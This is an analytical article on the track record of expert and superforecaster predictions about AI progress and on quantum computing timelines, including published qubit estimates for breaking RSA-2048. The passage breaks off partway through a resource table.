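Results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, call for more caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert forecast scores of 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out under the post that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models, which had solved one each, had solved three different problems between them. With so few problems,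 solving one more by luck adds almost seven percentage points to a score. The organizers also change the problems over time, so a later set could be harder. The forecast that 33 percent would take five years was still wrong, but the exact size of the error is fairly meaningless.

METR, which tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. When the panel's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and forecasters expected it to roughly double by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an Anthropic model to its results on May 8, while the survey was still open, and the record rose to just over three hours. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by December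 was on track.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the experts' forecast as a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about a year after the panelists answered, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the panelists' forecast would earn a respectable Brier score of 0.16. Todd gave a 7 percent chance that it would happen by December 2027, which would earn a very poor 0.86. The score for the 2040 forecast therefore doesn't show how much the date surprised people.

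More recent surveys have moved toward questions that will take much longer to settle. In a survey conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the U.S., UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds that on June 12, just after the survey closed, the U.S. government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as restricting a first release because the company had already released the models, so someone who correctly predicted government intervention within weeks would have received no credit under the question's rules.

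The tenth survey, in June and July, asked about health and wealth under different speeds of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress to 2030 is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Each forecast is conditional on a different speed of progress, so at most one of them can be checked against the actual outcome, and not before 2050.

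The panel has also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters at ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and machine forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute published the answers in February 2026. Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters and has a commercial interest in the matter, disputed the institute's summary of the superforecasters' answers in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), objecting to the word "bullish". By July, the institute had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were probably level with superforecasters.

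### A scenario question that did not ask for a probability

LEAP's organizers asked experts what percentage of the project's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for the state of AI. In that scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. The average expert answered 23 percent. This became one of LEAP's most quotable early findings, stated as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030, although the question didn't ask for that probability.

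The two quantities can be far apart. A panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid. In general, the expected share of "rapid" votes is

P(rapid) × (share voting "rapid" if it is) + P(not rapid) × (share voting "rapid" if it isn't).

Someone might give rapid progress a 10 percent chance, and expect 80 percent of the panel to recognize it if it comes and 17 percent to think it has come even if it hasn't. That person should answer 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.17, or about 23 percent. The published figure would then be more than double the person's real estimate.

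Critics raised this in November 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording of its report. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction and credit the blogger titotal with a detailed explanation of the mistake. The report now describes the 23 percent as the expected share of panelists. It is still a checkable forecast for 2030, but it shouldn't appear in a list of people's probabilities for transformative AI.

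When a milestone is too vague for a strict rule, it is reasonable to ask experts to forecast the panel's future opinion instead. In the eighth survey, the organizers asked for the probability that more than half of panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. The median expert said 80 percent. That is a true probability, because more than half of the panelists will either agree or not.

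### Forecasters who were about right

Forecasters in these records often underestimated AI progress, but those in a tournament on the subject that Metaculus began in 2019 showed little overall bias in either direction.

A later group did well on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses. The participants came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and they were unusual in that half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. They could also give 80 percent ranges, which they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

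| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
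| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Most participants answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24 percent, which gave them an advantage. Even so, it is odd that a self-selected group of enthusiasts, many of them early in their careers, beat LEAP's more distinguished panel, which had several more months of information. The enthusiasts forecast 40 percent for the end of 2025. Todd, answering LEAP's questions in August 2025, forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, and most of the panel was lower.

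"About right on benchmarks" is a little generous, because two of the five median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high, and two were too low by 13 and 20 points. Epoch AI reached its favorable verdict when it believed the OSWorld score was 66.3 percent, a figure it later revised upward.

The participants' clear failure was underestimating the companies' revenue. They had started from an out-of-date figure, but Epoch AI calculated that even tripling a better one over a year would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold. The participants also greatly overestimated how much Americans would worry about technology.

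The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, close to the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent on each question would have scored.

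*AI 2027* is the main example of a forecast that was too fast, at least by its writers' own assessment. They estimated that 2025 progress ran at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, but accuracy varied a lot between measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. OpenAI did not reach the valuation they had predicted for June until October.

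They preferred the lower overall figure because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. On coding, measured progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of their forecasting model. It ran at only 0.66 times the pace of a graph they had published with an error in it, so anyone relying on the graph would have thought AI was badly behind schedule.

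The AI Futures Project graded its *AI 2027* scenario less harshly in 2026 than it had before, estimating that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario by September 2026. According to Todd, the largest AI company in *AI 2027* was earning $38 billion a year at that point, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

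In October 2026 Todd ranked the main groups of forecasters by how well they had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months. They did far better than the cultured meat companies, which had missed nearly all the deadlines that had passed by 2021.

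Todd also assessed his own forecasts. He judged that about three of the projections in his March 2025 article were on track and three or four were too slow. Of the five LEAP forecasts he could assess, three had outcomes within his stated range and the other two were much too low. He correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, but so did most other forecasters.

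However, scoring these forecasts in October, before their deadline, will turn up more that were too slow than too fast, because benchmark records only go up. If the record is already 94 percent, a December forecast of 32 percent is plainly too low, but nobody can call a forecast of 100 percent too high until December has passed. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 looks too high, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss.

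This can't account for the gap on FrontierMath, which was very large, or for the results of the 2022 tournament, whose organizers waited for the questions to resolve. It does weaken the ranking of company leaders, whose boldest promises are often still pending. "Six to 18 months" is also a loose standard, because a promise that takes three times as long as stated is a significant error for a company that has to plan around it.

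### Why specialists did better than superforecasters on AI

The specialists may have understood the technology better, including which methods were still improving and which problems researchers were about to solve. Or they may have been more willing to trust trend lines. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them largely by taking steady trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Superforecasters developed their skills on political and economic questions, where less usually changes than the news suggests. Expecting little change works well for forecasting coups and wars, but it led them to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks.

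Todd describes making a version of this mistake himself. If a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20, but someone who sees the first rise as a gain of two points will expect 10 to become 12. Forecasters who thought in points were bound to fall behind, at least until scores got near 100 percent and the doubling had to stop.

The climate results suggest that specialists may simply be more hopeful about the technology they work on. They again expected more progress than superforecasters, but this time their forecasts were less accurate. Their hydrogen forecast was further from the real price, and their carbon capture forecast was 60 times too high, compared with 32 times for superforecasters. If so, specialists would beat outsiders when progress is fast and lose to them when it is slow, even if both groups were equally skilled. Four AI measures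 and two climate ones are too few to settle this, but the results fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that specialists know more.

The gap may also be closing. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. It would be a mistake to keep adjusting superforecasters' dates for a bias they showed in 2022.

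Forecasters who are accurate about AI capabilities can also be wrong about other aspects of AI. Nardo reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, and finds that most of its technical claims held up, including its prediction of chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning. Most of its claims about politics, geopolitics and culture did not hold up.

### How many independent tests there have been

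Four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence of bias if they share a cause. A better language model tends to score higher on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all at once, so someone who underestimated the models in general would miss on all three. Epoch AI notes that its five benchmarks may also all reflect a single underlying level of capability.

Statisticians have a standard way of adjusting for this. If n questions have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

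n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With four questions and a correlation of 0.7, chosen here only for illustration, the answer is 1.3. With 40 questions it is still only 1.4. Adding more AI benchmarks to a tournament barely helps, whereas a question about something unrelated would add nearly a full unit of evidence.

How strongly the 2022 results suggest bias depends heavily on how correlated the four questions were. If each probability in the tournament's table is the chance a group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a calibrated group's probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent and average about 50. The superforecasters averaged 9.7 percent. Calibrated forecasters would average that low about once in 1,000 tries if the questions were independent, and about once in ten if they always moved together. For the specialists, who averaged 24.6 percent,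 the figures are one in 25 and one in four. The true odds are somewhere between these extremes, so there is decent evidence that superforecasters were biased toward underestimating AI progress in 2022, but rather little that specialists were.

Having many forecasters doesn't make up for having few outcomes to test them on. In the AI Digest survey, participants gave 906 usable 80 percent ranges, and about 77 percent of them contained the outcome, close to the 80 percent expected with perfect calibration. But all those ranges concerned just seven outcomes, and if revenue had grown more slowly that year, dozens of people would have looked better at once.

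There have been only a few fairly separate tests of AI forecasts over several years. Forecasts made in 2022 underestimated the pace of progress, those for 2025 had mixed results, and LEAP's first forecasts again mostly underestimated it. All of these tests cover AI during a period of unusually heavy investment. They justify moving a typical expert's AI forecast somewhat earlier, but they aren't enough to determine how much earlier, and they don't justify moving forecasts for quantum computers.

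### Short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs

So far there is no sign that the people who best forecast next year's benchmarks are also the ones to trust about 2040. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the risk of human extinction and other disasters by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. Members of the AI Futures Project did well, with one finishing 10th of 413, but the project acknowledges in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that some of their worst answers came from expecting too much progress.

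These findings don't show that accuracy is useless for choosing whom to believe, because few questions have resolved and the most accurate participants may have been lucky. People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean, as Lifland and Erdil do. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent.

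## Repeated surveys of AI researchers and quantum computing specialists

Surveys that repeat the same questions show how specialists' expectations change as a technology develops. AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, and Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed quantum computing specialists since 2019. The AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do dozens of separate tasks, many of which it has since done. The quantum survey asked how likely it was that a single kind of machine would be built by various dates, and nobody has yet demonstrated one.

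### Who answers the AI surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. A fourth survey, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, and the group published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

About one in six of the people contacted in 2022 and 2023 took part, which could bias the results if those who answered think differently from those who didn't. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe several precautions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They paid respondents $50, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate, and told invitees only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". They also looked up several hundred people who had answered and several hundred who hadn't, to compare the two groups. People who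 had studied in Asia expected human-level AI about 11 years sooner than others and were slightly less likely to respond, so the published dates may be a little late.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier survey, had a more serious problem of this kind. It polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. Among people who had attended conferences on human-level AI, 65 percent replied, compared with 10 percent of a Greek association of AI researchers. The conference attendees were a fifth of the people invited but gave about two-fifths of the answers. Their median date for machines that could do most human jobs was 2040, which was also the overall median. The other groups' medians were eight to ten years later.

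### How the median dates moved

AI Impacts asks two questions about human-level AI. The first is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second is when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both are about what is feasible, regardless of adoption. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the organizers fit a smooth curve to each set and average the curves.

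| Survey | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 10% chance, all occupations | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The median forecast for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but this doesn't explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that forecasts from respondents in the old and new venues differed by only about three months.

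Müller and Bostrom say that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. The AI Impacts medians instead fell from 45 years ahead in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

After a year of striking progress in AI, researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less than their more distant forecast for all tasks together. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of one year. Forecasts for nearby tasks do have less room to move, since a date eight years away can't come forward by 13.

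### How wording changes the answer

The two questions about human-level AI should have similar answers. A machine that does every task better than people can presumably do every job, yet in 2023 the median for occupations was 69 years later than the median for tasks. The 2023 respondents as a group also expected machines to surpass humans at every task before machines could replace surgeons or AI researchers. The group's dates can't all be right, although each respondent may have been consistent, because different people answered the different questions.

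Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider specific workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first of a job that is hard to automate may well make full automation seem further away.

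A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance. The other half gave the probability for fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. In 2023 the median for all tasks was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second, a larger difference than the 13-year shift that followed ChatGPT's release.

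The organizers also estimated the date a third way. They asked people how far their own area of AI had advanced toward human level since they joined it, then assumed progress would continue at the same speed. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would have 20 years to go. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 for the direct question about tasks and 93 for the one about occupations.

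The forecast also depends on how organizers combine answers. The median in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late dates raise a mean. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median individual answer for all occupations was 100 years, while averaging the respondents' curves gave 122 years.

These effects make any single survey's median unreliable, but changes between surveys are more trustworthy because AI Impacts keeps using both versions of its questions. In 2023, even the version that produced later dates gave an earlier median than the 2022 median for both versions combined.

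### Milestones that came early and late

AI Impacts also asks about specific tasks, some of which AI can now do. The table compares median dates from the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), with what happened.

| Task | 2016 median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | About on time: an AI beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
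| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | About 2022 | Late |
| Translate most text about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About on time |
| Write a high school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals | About 2060 | More than 30 years early, if 2026 counts |

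The last result depends on how strictly one reads the task, which requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026, but people had posed those problems.

A task with a median forecast of 2050 can only have a result today if it came early, so this table doesn't show that researchers usually expect AI too late. Tasks whose forecast dates have passed give a fairer test, and on those the researchers were right at most half the time. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks from 2016 with later surveys, and by 2023 the forecasts for 15 of them had moved to later dates. Respondents in 2023 also expected machines to replace truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons later than respondents in 2016 did.

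Part of that movement could come from stricter readings of the tasks, since the organizers kept every task on the list, even those they thought AI had already done. But people who had expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022 were simply too optimistic. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that robots still have far to go in the home, although the best models match or exceed people at competition mathematics.

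In a single survey, the same researchers expected advances in robotics too early and in mathematics far too late. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament similarly erred in opposite directions on climate technology and AI.

### The 2054 median for a famous open problem

In October 2026 Todd pointed out that the December 2024 survey's median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI apparently solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

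According to Grace and colleagues, the 2023 survey described an AI that is given a list of famous open problems, such as the Millennium problems, and has to "solve one without more input from humans". AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the surveys use almost entirely identical questions each year, so respondents in 2024 probably saw the same or very similar text.

Some of this wording makes the task easier than "solve a Millennium problem". The AI can choose from a long list and needs to solve only one problem. The survey also counts a task as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try, so the milestone could be reached before anyone announces a solution. The requirement of no further human input makes the task harder, because a proof that came out of months of conversation with mathematicians wouldn't count. None of these details would come close to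 closing a gap of about 28 years.

The 2054 date also rests on fewer estimates than "the median estimate of over 1,000 researchers" suggests. AI Impacts gives most questions to only a fraction of its respondents, and in 2023 each task received around 250 estimates. A median of 2054 also leaves some chance of a solution by 2026. In 2023, the group put the 10 percent date for all tasks four years away and the median 24 years away. If the answers about mathematics had a similar distribution, the 10 percent date would have been around the end of 2029, and the chance of a solution by late 2026 would have been below 10 percent. That forecast would earn a Brier score above 0.81, which is a bad miss.

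The researchers hadn't been getting closer to the right answer. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2023 survey put the same milestone 27 years away, or about 2050. The 2024 date was about four years later than that. The date for publishable theorems also showed no clear change between 2022 and 2023, while the date for human-level AI came forward by 13 years. The estimated change in the theorem date is uncertain by about seven years in each direction, so the surveys could have missed a modest shift.

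Grace and colleagues don't present their respondents as good forecasters. They point to wide disagreement between individuals and to how much the wording of questions affected the answers. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive. The surveys are good evidence of what AI researchers believe, but not necessarily of when the technology will arrive.

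### The Quantum Threat Timeline Reports

Mosca and Piani's survey asks how likely it is that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours or less will exist within periods ranging from five to 30 years. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organization that studies financial risk, publishes the results. The table shows the four latest editions.

| Edition | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
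|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6% (high) | 27% (high) | – |
| 2023 | 11% (high) | 31% (high) | 33% (low) |
| 2024 | 14% (high) | 19–34% | – |
| 2025 | – | 28–49% | 51–70% |

There are gaps because the summaries highlight different periods in different years. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), and those for 2024 come from *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024).

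The "high" figure averages the tops of the experts' bands, and the "low" figure averages the bottoms. If one expert picks 5 to 30 percent and another picks 30 to 70 percent, the low figure is 17.5 percent and the high figure is 50 percent. Mosca and Piani call these the pessimistic and optimistic interpretations. "Optimistic" here means optimistic about building the machine, which would be bad for anyone relying on RSA.

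The resulting range is a poor measure of how much experts disagree. If every expert picked 30 to 70 percent, the published range would be 30 to 70 percent even though they all agreed. The range also isn't a margin of error, and the true chance could easily lie outside it. Headline writers who use only the top of the range are assuming that every expert meant the highest number in the chosen band.

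### Whether the quantum experts changed their minds

The ten-year probability rises in every edition, but the ten years also start later each time, so the rise does not by itself show growing confidence. An expert who never changes her mind will give a higher probability for 2033 than for 2032 because there is another year in which to build the machine. Arranging the high averages by the year each period ends removes this effect.

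| Chance that the machine exists by | High average | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 2022 |
| 2028 | 11% | 2023 |
| 2029 | 14% | 2024 |
| 2032 | 27% | 2022 |
| 2033 | 31% | 2023 |
| 2034 | 34% | 2024 |
| 2035 | 49% | 2025 |

The first six figures lie close to a line that rises by about four percentage points a year, so experts whose beliefs stayed the same from 2022 to 2024 could have produced all of them. Extending that line gives about 38 percent for 2035, but the experts surveyed in 2025 gave 49 percent. About 11 points of the 15-point rise since 2024 therefore look like a real change of opinion.

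Some of those 11 points could come from changes in the panel, which shrank from 37 experts in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. With 26 people, one expert moving from a band ending at 30 percent to one ending at 70 percent raises the high average by 1.5 points. The whole change would require about seven such moves, so a few new panelists probably aren't enough to explain it.

The 2025 answers imply a median date of about 2035 on the high reading and 2040 on the low one. Mosca and Piani say the timeline has accelerated since earlier reports. This fairly describes the 2025 edition, but the figures for the previous two editions show little sign of acceleration.

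### Five-year forecasts that have run out

The five-year periods in the 2019 and 2020 editions have ended, and the one in the 2021 edition is ending now. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that can break RSA-2048, so the experts who thought one unlikely within five years were right. In December 2024, Mosca and Piani wrote that existing quantum processors were still far from being able to do this.

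This success shows very little about the panels' skill. If the first panels were about as cautious as the 2022 panel, whose upper average estimate was 6 percent, their Brier score would be 0.0036, which is almost perfect. But someone who knew nothing about quantum computing and said 1 percent would have scored even better.

Suppose we trust two experts equally, and one gives the machine a 6 percent chance of arriving within five years while the other gives it 1 percent. If five years pass without the machine, our confidence in the second expert should rise from 50 percent to only 51, because the first gave that outcome a 94 percent chance and the second gave it 99 percent. The two could still disagree by decades about when the machine will arrive.

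The AI surveys contain equally uninformative successes. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10 percent chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2022, and respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 10 percent chance of machines better than humans at every task by 2025. Neither happened, so each forecast scores 0.01. If these were the only AI forecasts with known outcomes, AI researchers would look like excellent forecasters, and no one would know how wrong they were about mathematics.

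### The interests of the people running the surveys

Mosca is a co-founder and chief executive of evolutionQ, a company that works on protecting data from quantum computers, and Piani is a senior research analyst there. They disclose these roles in their reports, where they also urge organizations to act without delay. A company in this business gains when organizations take that advice.

The reports' case for urgency rests on a simple rule, known as the Mosca inequality. An organization has a problem if

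years its data must stay secret + years needed to change its encryption > years until the quantum computer arrives.

A bank that must keep records secret for ten years and needs five years to change its systems should therefore look at the 15-year column, where the 2025 experts gave a probability of at least 51 percent. This rule holds regardless of who sells the new encryption. The conflict of interest matters more for choices that readers can't easily check, such as which experts to invite and which figure to put first. The 2023 summary, for example, led with the high averages for five and ten years and gave a low average only for 15 years.

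Readers might have a similar worry about the AI surveys, whose funders include organizations concerned about dangers from AI. AI Impacts replies that funding for such work has been easy to find and that it paid much of the money to respondents to reduce bias. Its stronger defense is that it contacts every author it can find from a fixed list of venues. Readers can check that rule, but they have to trust the quantum reports' choice of a few dozen leading specialists.

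The quantum specialists may also be too optimistic about their own technology, and we can't tell from the survey until more of its forecasts come due.

### What the two groups have in common

Both groups kept their forecasts steady for several years and then moved them much earlier, AI researchers in 2023 and quantum specialists in 2025. Such large revisions suggest that respondents either missed something important in their earlier forecasts or overreacted to recent news in their later ones. For AI, the milestones reached since 2023 make overreaction the less likely explanation, at least for intellectual tasks. For quantum computing, nothing has happened yet that could show which explanation is right.

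The surveys don't show that AI researchers and quantum specialists err in the same direction. The AI researchers' largest known mistake was expecting AI to develop mathematical ability decades later than it did, and Forecasting Research Institute surveys found a similar, smaller mistake about hard programming problems. These mistakes might suggest that quantum specialists are also too cautious, while AI researchers' excessive optimism about robots would suggest a later quantum date, because a quantum computer, like a robot, is a physical machine that has to work reliably outside a simulation. Choosing between these comparisons requires knowledge of quantum engineering, which the AI surveys don't provide.

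Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, complain that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts with which to test calibration. This is true of forecasts of human-level AI, but for lesser milestones AI researchers have a much fuller record than quantum specialists, mainly because of what the survey organizers asked. By 2023 AI Impacts was asking about 39 tasks, ranging from simple computer code to famous mathematical problems, and companies release new models that people can test on these tasks within days. Mosca and Piani mainly ask about a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048. Quantum computers could improve a hundredfold and still be unable to do that, so even a large advance might not change the answer to their question.

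Asking the quantum experts to date intermediate steps, such as factoring much smaller numbers or running long calculations without errors, would produce a track record much sooner. The 2024 summary contains one forecast, about which regions will lead the field in five years, that will come due before most of the others. Most of the experts thought North America would probably still lead, and 13 of 21 thought China might lead as well. The first ten-year forecasts for the code-breaking machine, from the 2019 edition, also come due in 2029.

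## Engineering estimates of when quantum computers will break encryption

Engineers can estimate when quantum computers will break RSA-2048 by working out how large and reliable a machine must be to do it, and how quickly existing machines are approaching that point. Other people can check each step, which they can't do with an expert's answer to a survey. But both the requirements and the rate of progress keep changing. Since 2019, published estimates of the number of qubits needed have fallen from about 20 million to as few as 11,000, although the lowest estimates rest on more optimistic assumptions about the hardware.

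### Why one reliable qubit takes hundreds of unreliable ones

A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer. Unlike an ordinary bit, it can hold a mixture of 0 and 1, called a superposition. Engineers make physical qubits from superconducting circuits or single atoms, and all of them are prone to errors. Gate fidelity is the share of operations that work correctly, so a fidelity of 99.9 percent means one error in a thousand operations. Craig Gidney (2025) calculated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* that breaking RSA-2048 takes about 6.5 billion operations of the most resource-intensive kind. A machine with one error in a thousand operations would go wrong almost as soon as it began the calculation.

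An ordinary computer can protect a bit by copying it and taking a majority vote. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?* explains that this fails for qubits because nobody can copy a qubit with unknown contents, and measuring it destroys the superposition. Engineers instead spread the information over a group of physical qubits and use extra ones to check repeatedly whether neighboring qubits still have the right relation to each other. A mismatch shows where an error probably happened without revealing the contents. The whole group works as one logical qubit.

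A bigger group can correct more errors, but it also has more parts that can fail. Which effect wins depends on whether the physical error rate is below a critical level, the threshold. For the surface code, a common way of arranging qubits on a flat grid, the threshold is about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, each step up in the size of the group multiplies the logical error rate by

physical error rate ÷ threshold.

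With a physical error rate of 0.1 percent, each step up in the size of the error-correcting code makes the logical qubit about ten times more reliable. At 0.5 percent, each step only halves the logical errors, and at 2 percent it doubles them. A machine with an error rate just above the threshold gains nothing from extra qubits, but a fairly small reduction in that rate can make the same design worth enlarging.

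### How the required machine shrank

In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), Gidney and Ekerå counted resources in the same basic way and estimated 20 million. They assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each linked only to its nearest neighbors, with one error per thousand operations. They also assumed that the machine would check for errors every microsecond and that its control system would react within ten microseconds. They described their figures as ballpark estimates with large uncertainties.

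Six years later Gidney kept all of these assumptions and reduced the estimate to under one million physical qubits. His design uses 430 physical qubits for each of 1,280 mostly idle logical qubits, and 1,352 for each of 131 active ones. Another 170,352 provide workspace, bringing the total to 897,864, which he rounded up to allow for problems. The savings came mainly from a method of approximate arithmetic that other researchers had published in 2024, denser storage of idle qubits, and a way to use fewer resources to prepare the special quantum states that the most demanding operations use up, none of which required better hardware.

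Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Other groups have since changed them:

- **Longer links.** Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, got below 100,000 qubits by linking qubits that aren't neighbors, which lets one group hold many logical qubits. The calculation would take about a month. On hardware a thousand times slower, such as atoms or ions, finishing in a month would take 2.7 to 9.5 million qubits.
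- **Movable atoms.** Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, estimated 97 days with about 102,000 atoms. A version with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would take years at best. They assumed an error check every millisecond, and recent experiments needed several.
- **Cat qubits.** These are superconducting circuits in which one of the two main kinds of error, the bit flip, becomes very rare. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimated 22,593 of them and just over three days. They assumed that a qubit would go about a century between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If it went only an hour, they would need about 45,000.

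The fourth column of the table multiplies the number of qubits by the running time in days.

| Published | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-days | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6 million | Flat grid, neighbor links |
| 2025 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 4.5 million | Flat grid, neighbor links |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | About 3 million | Longer links |
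| March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 10 million | Movable atoms |
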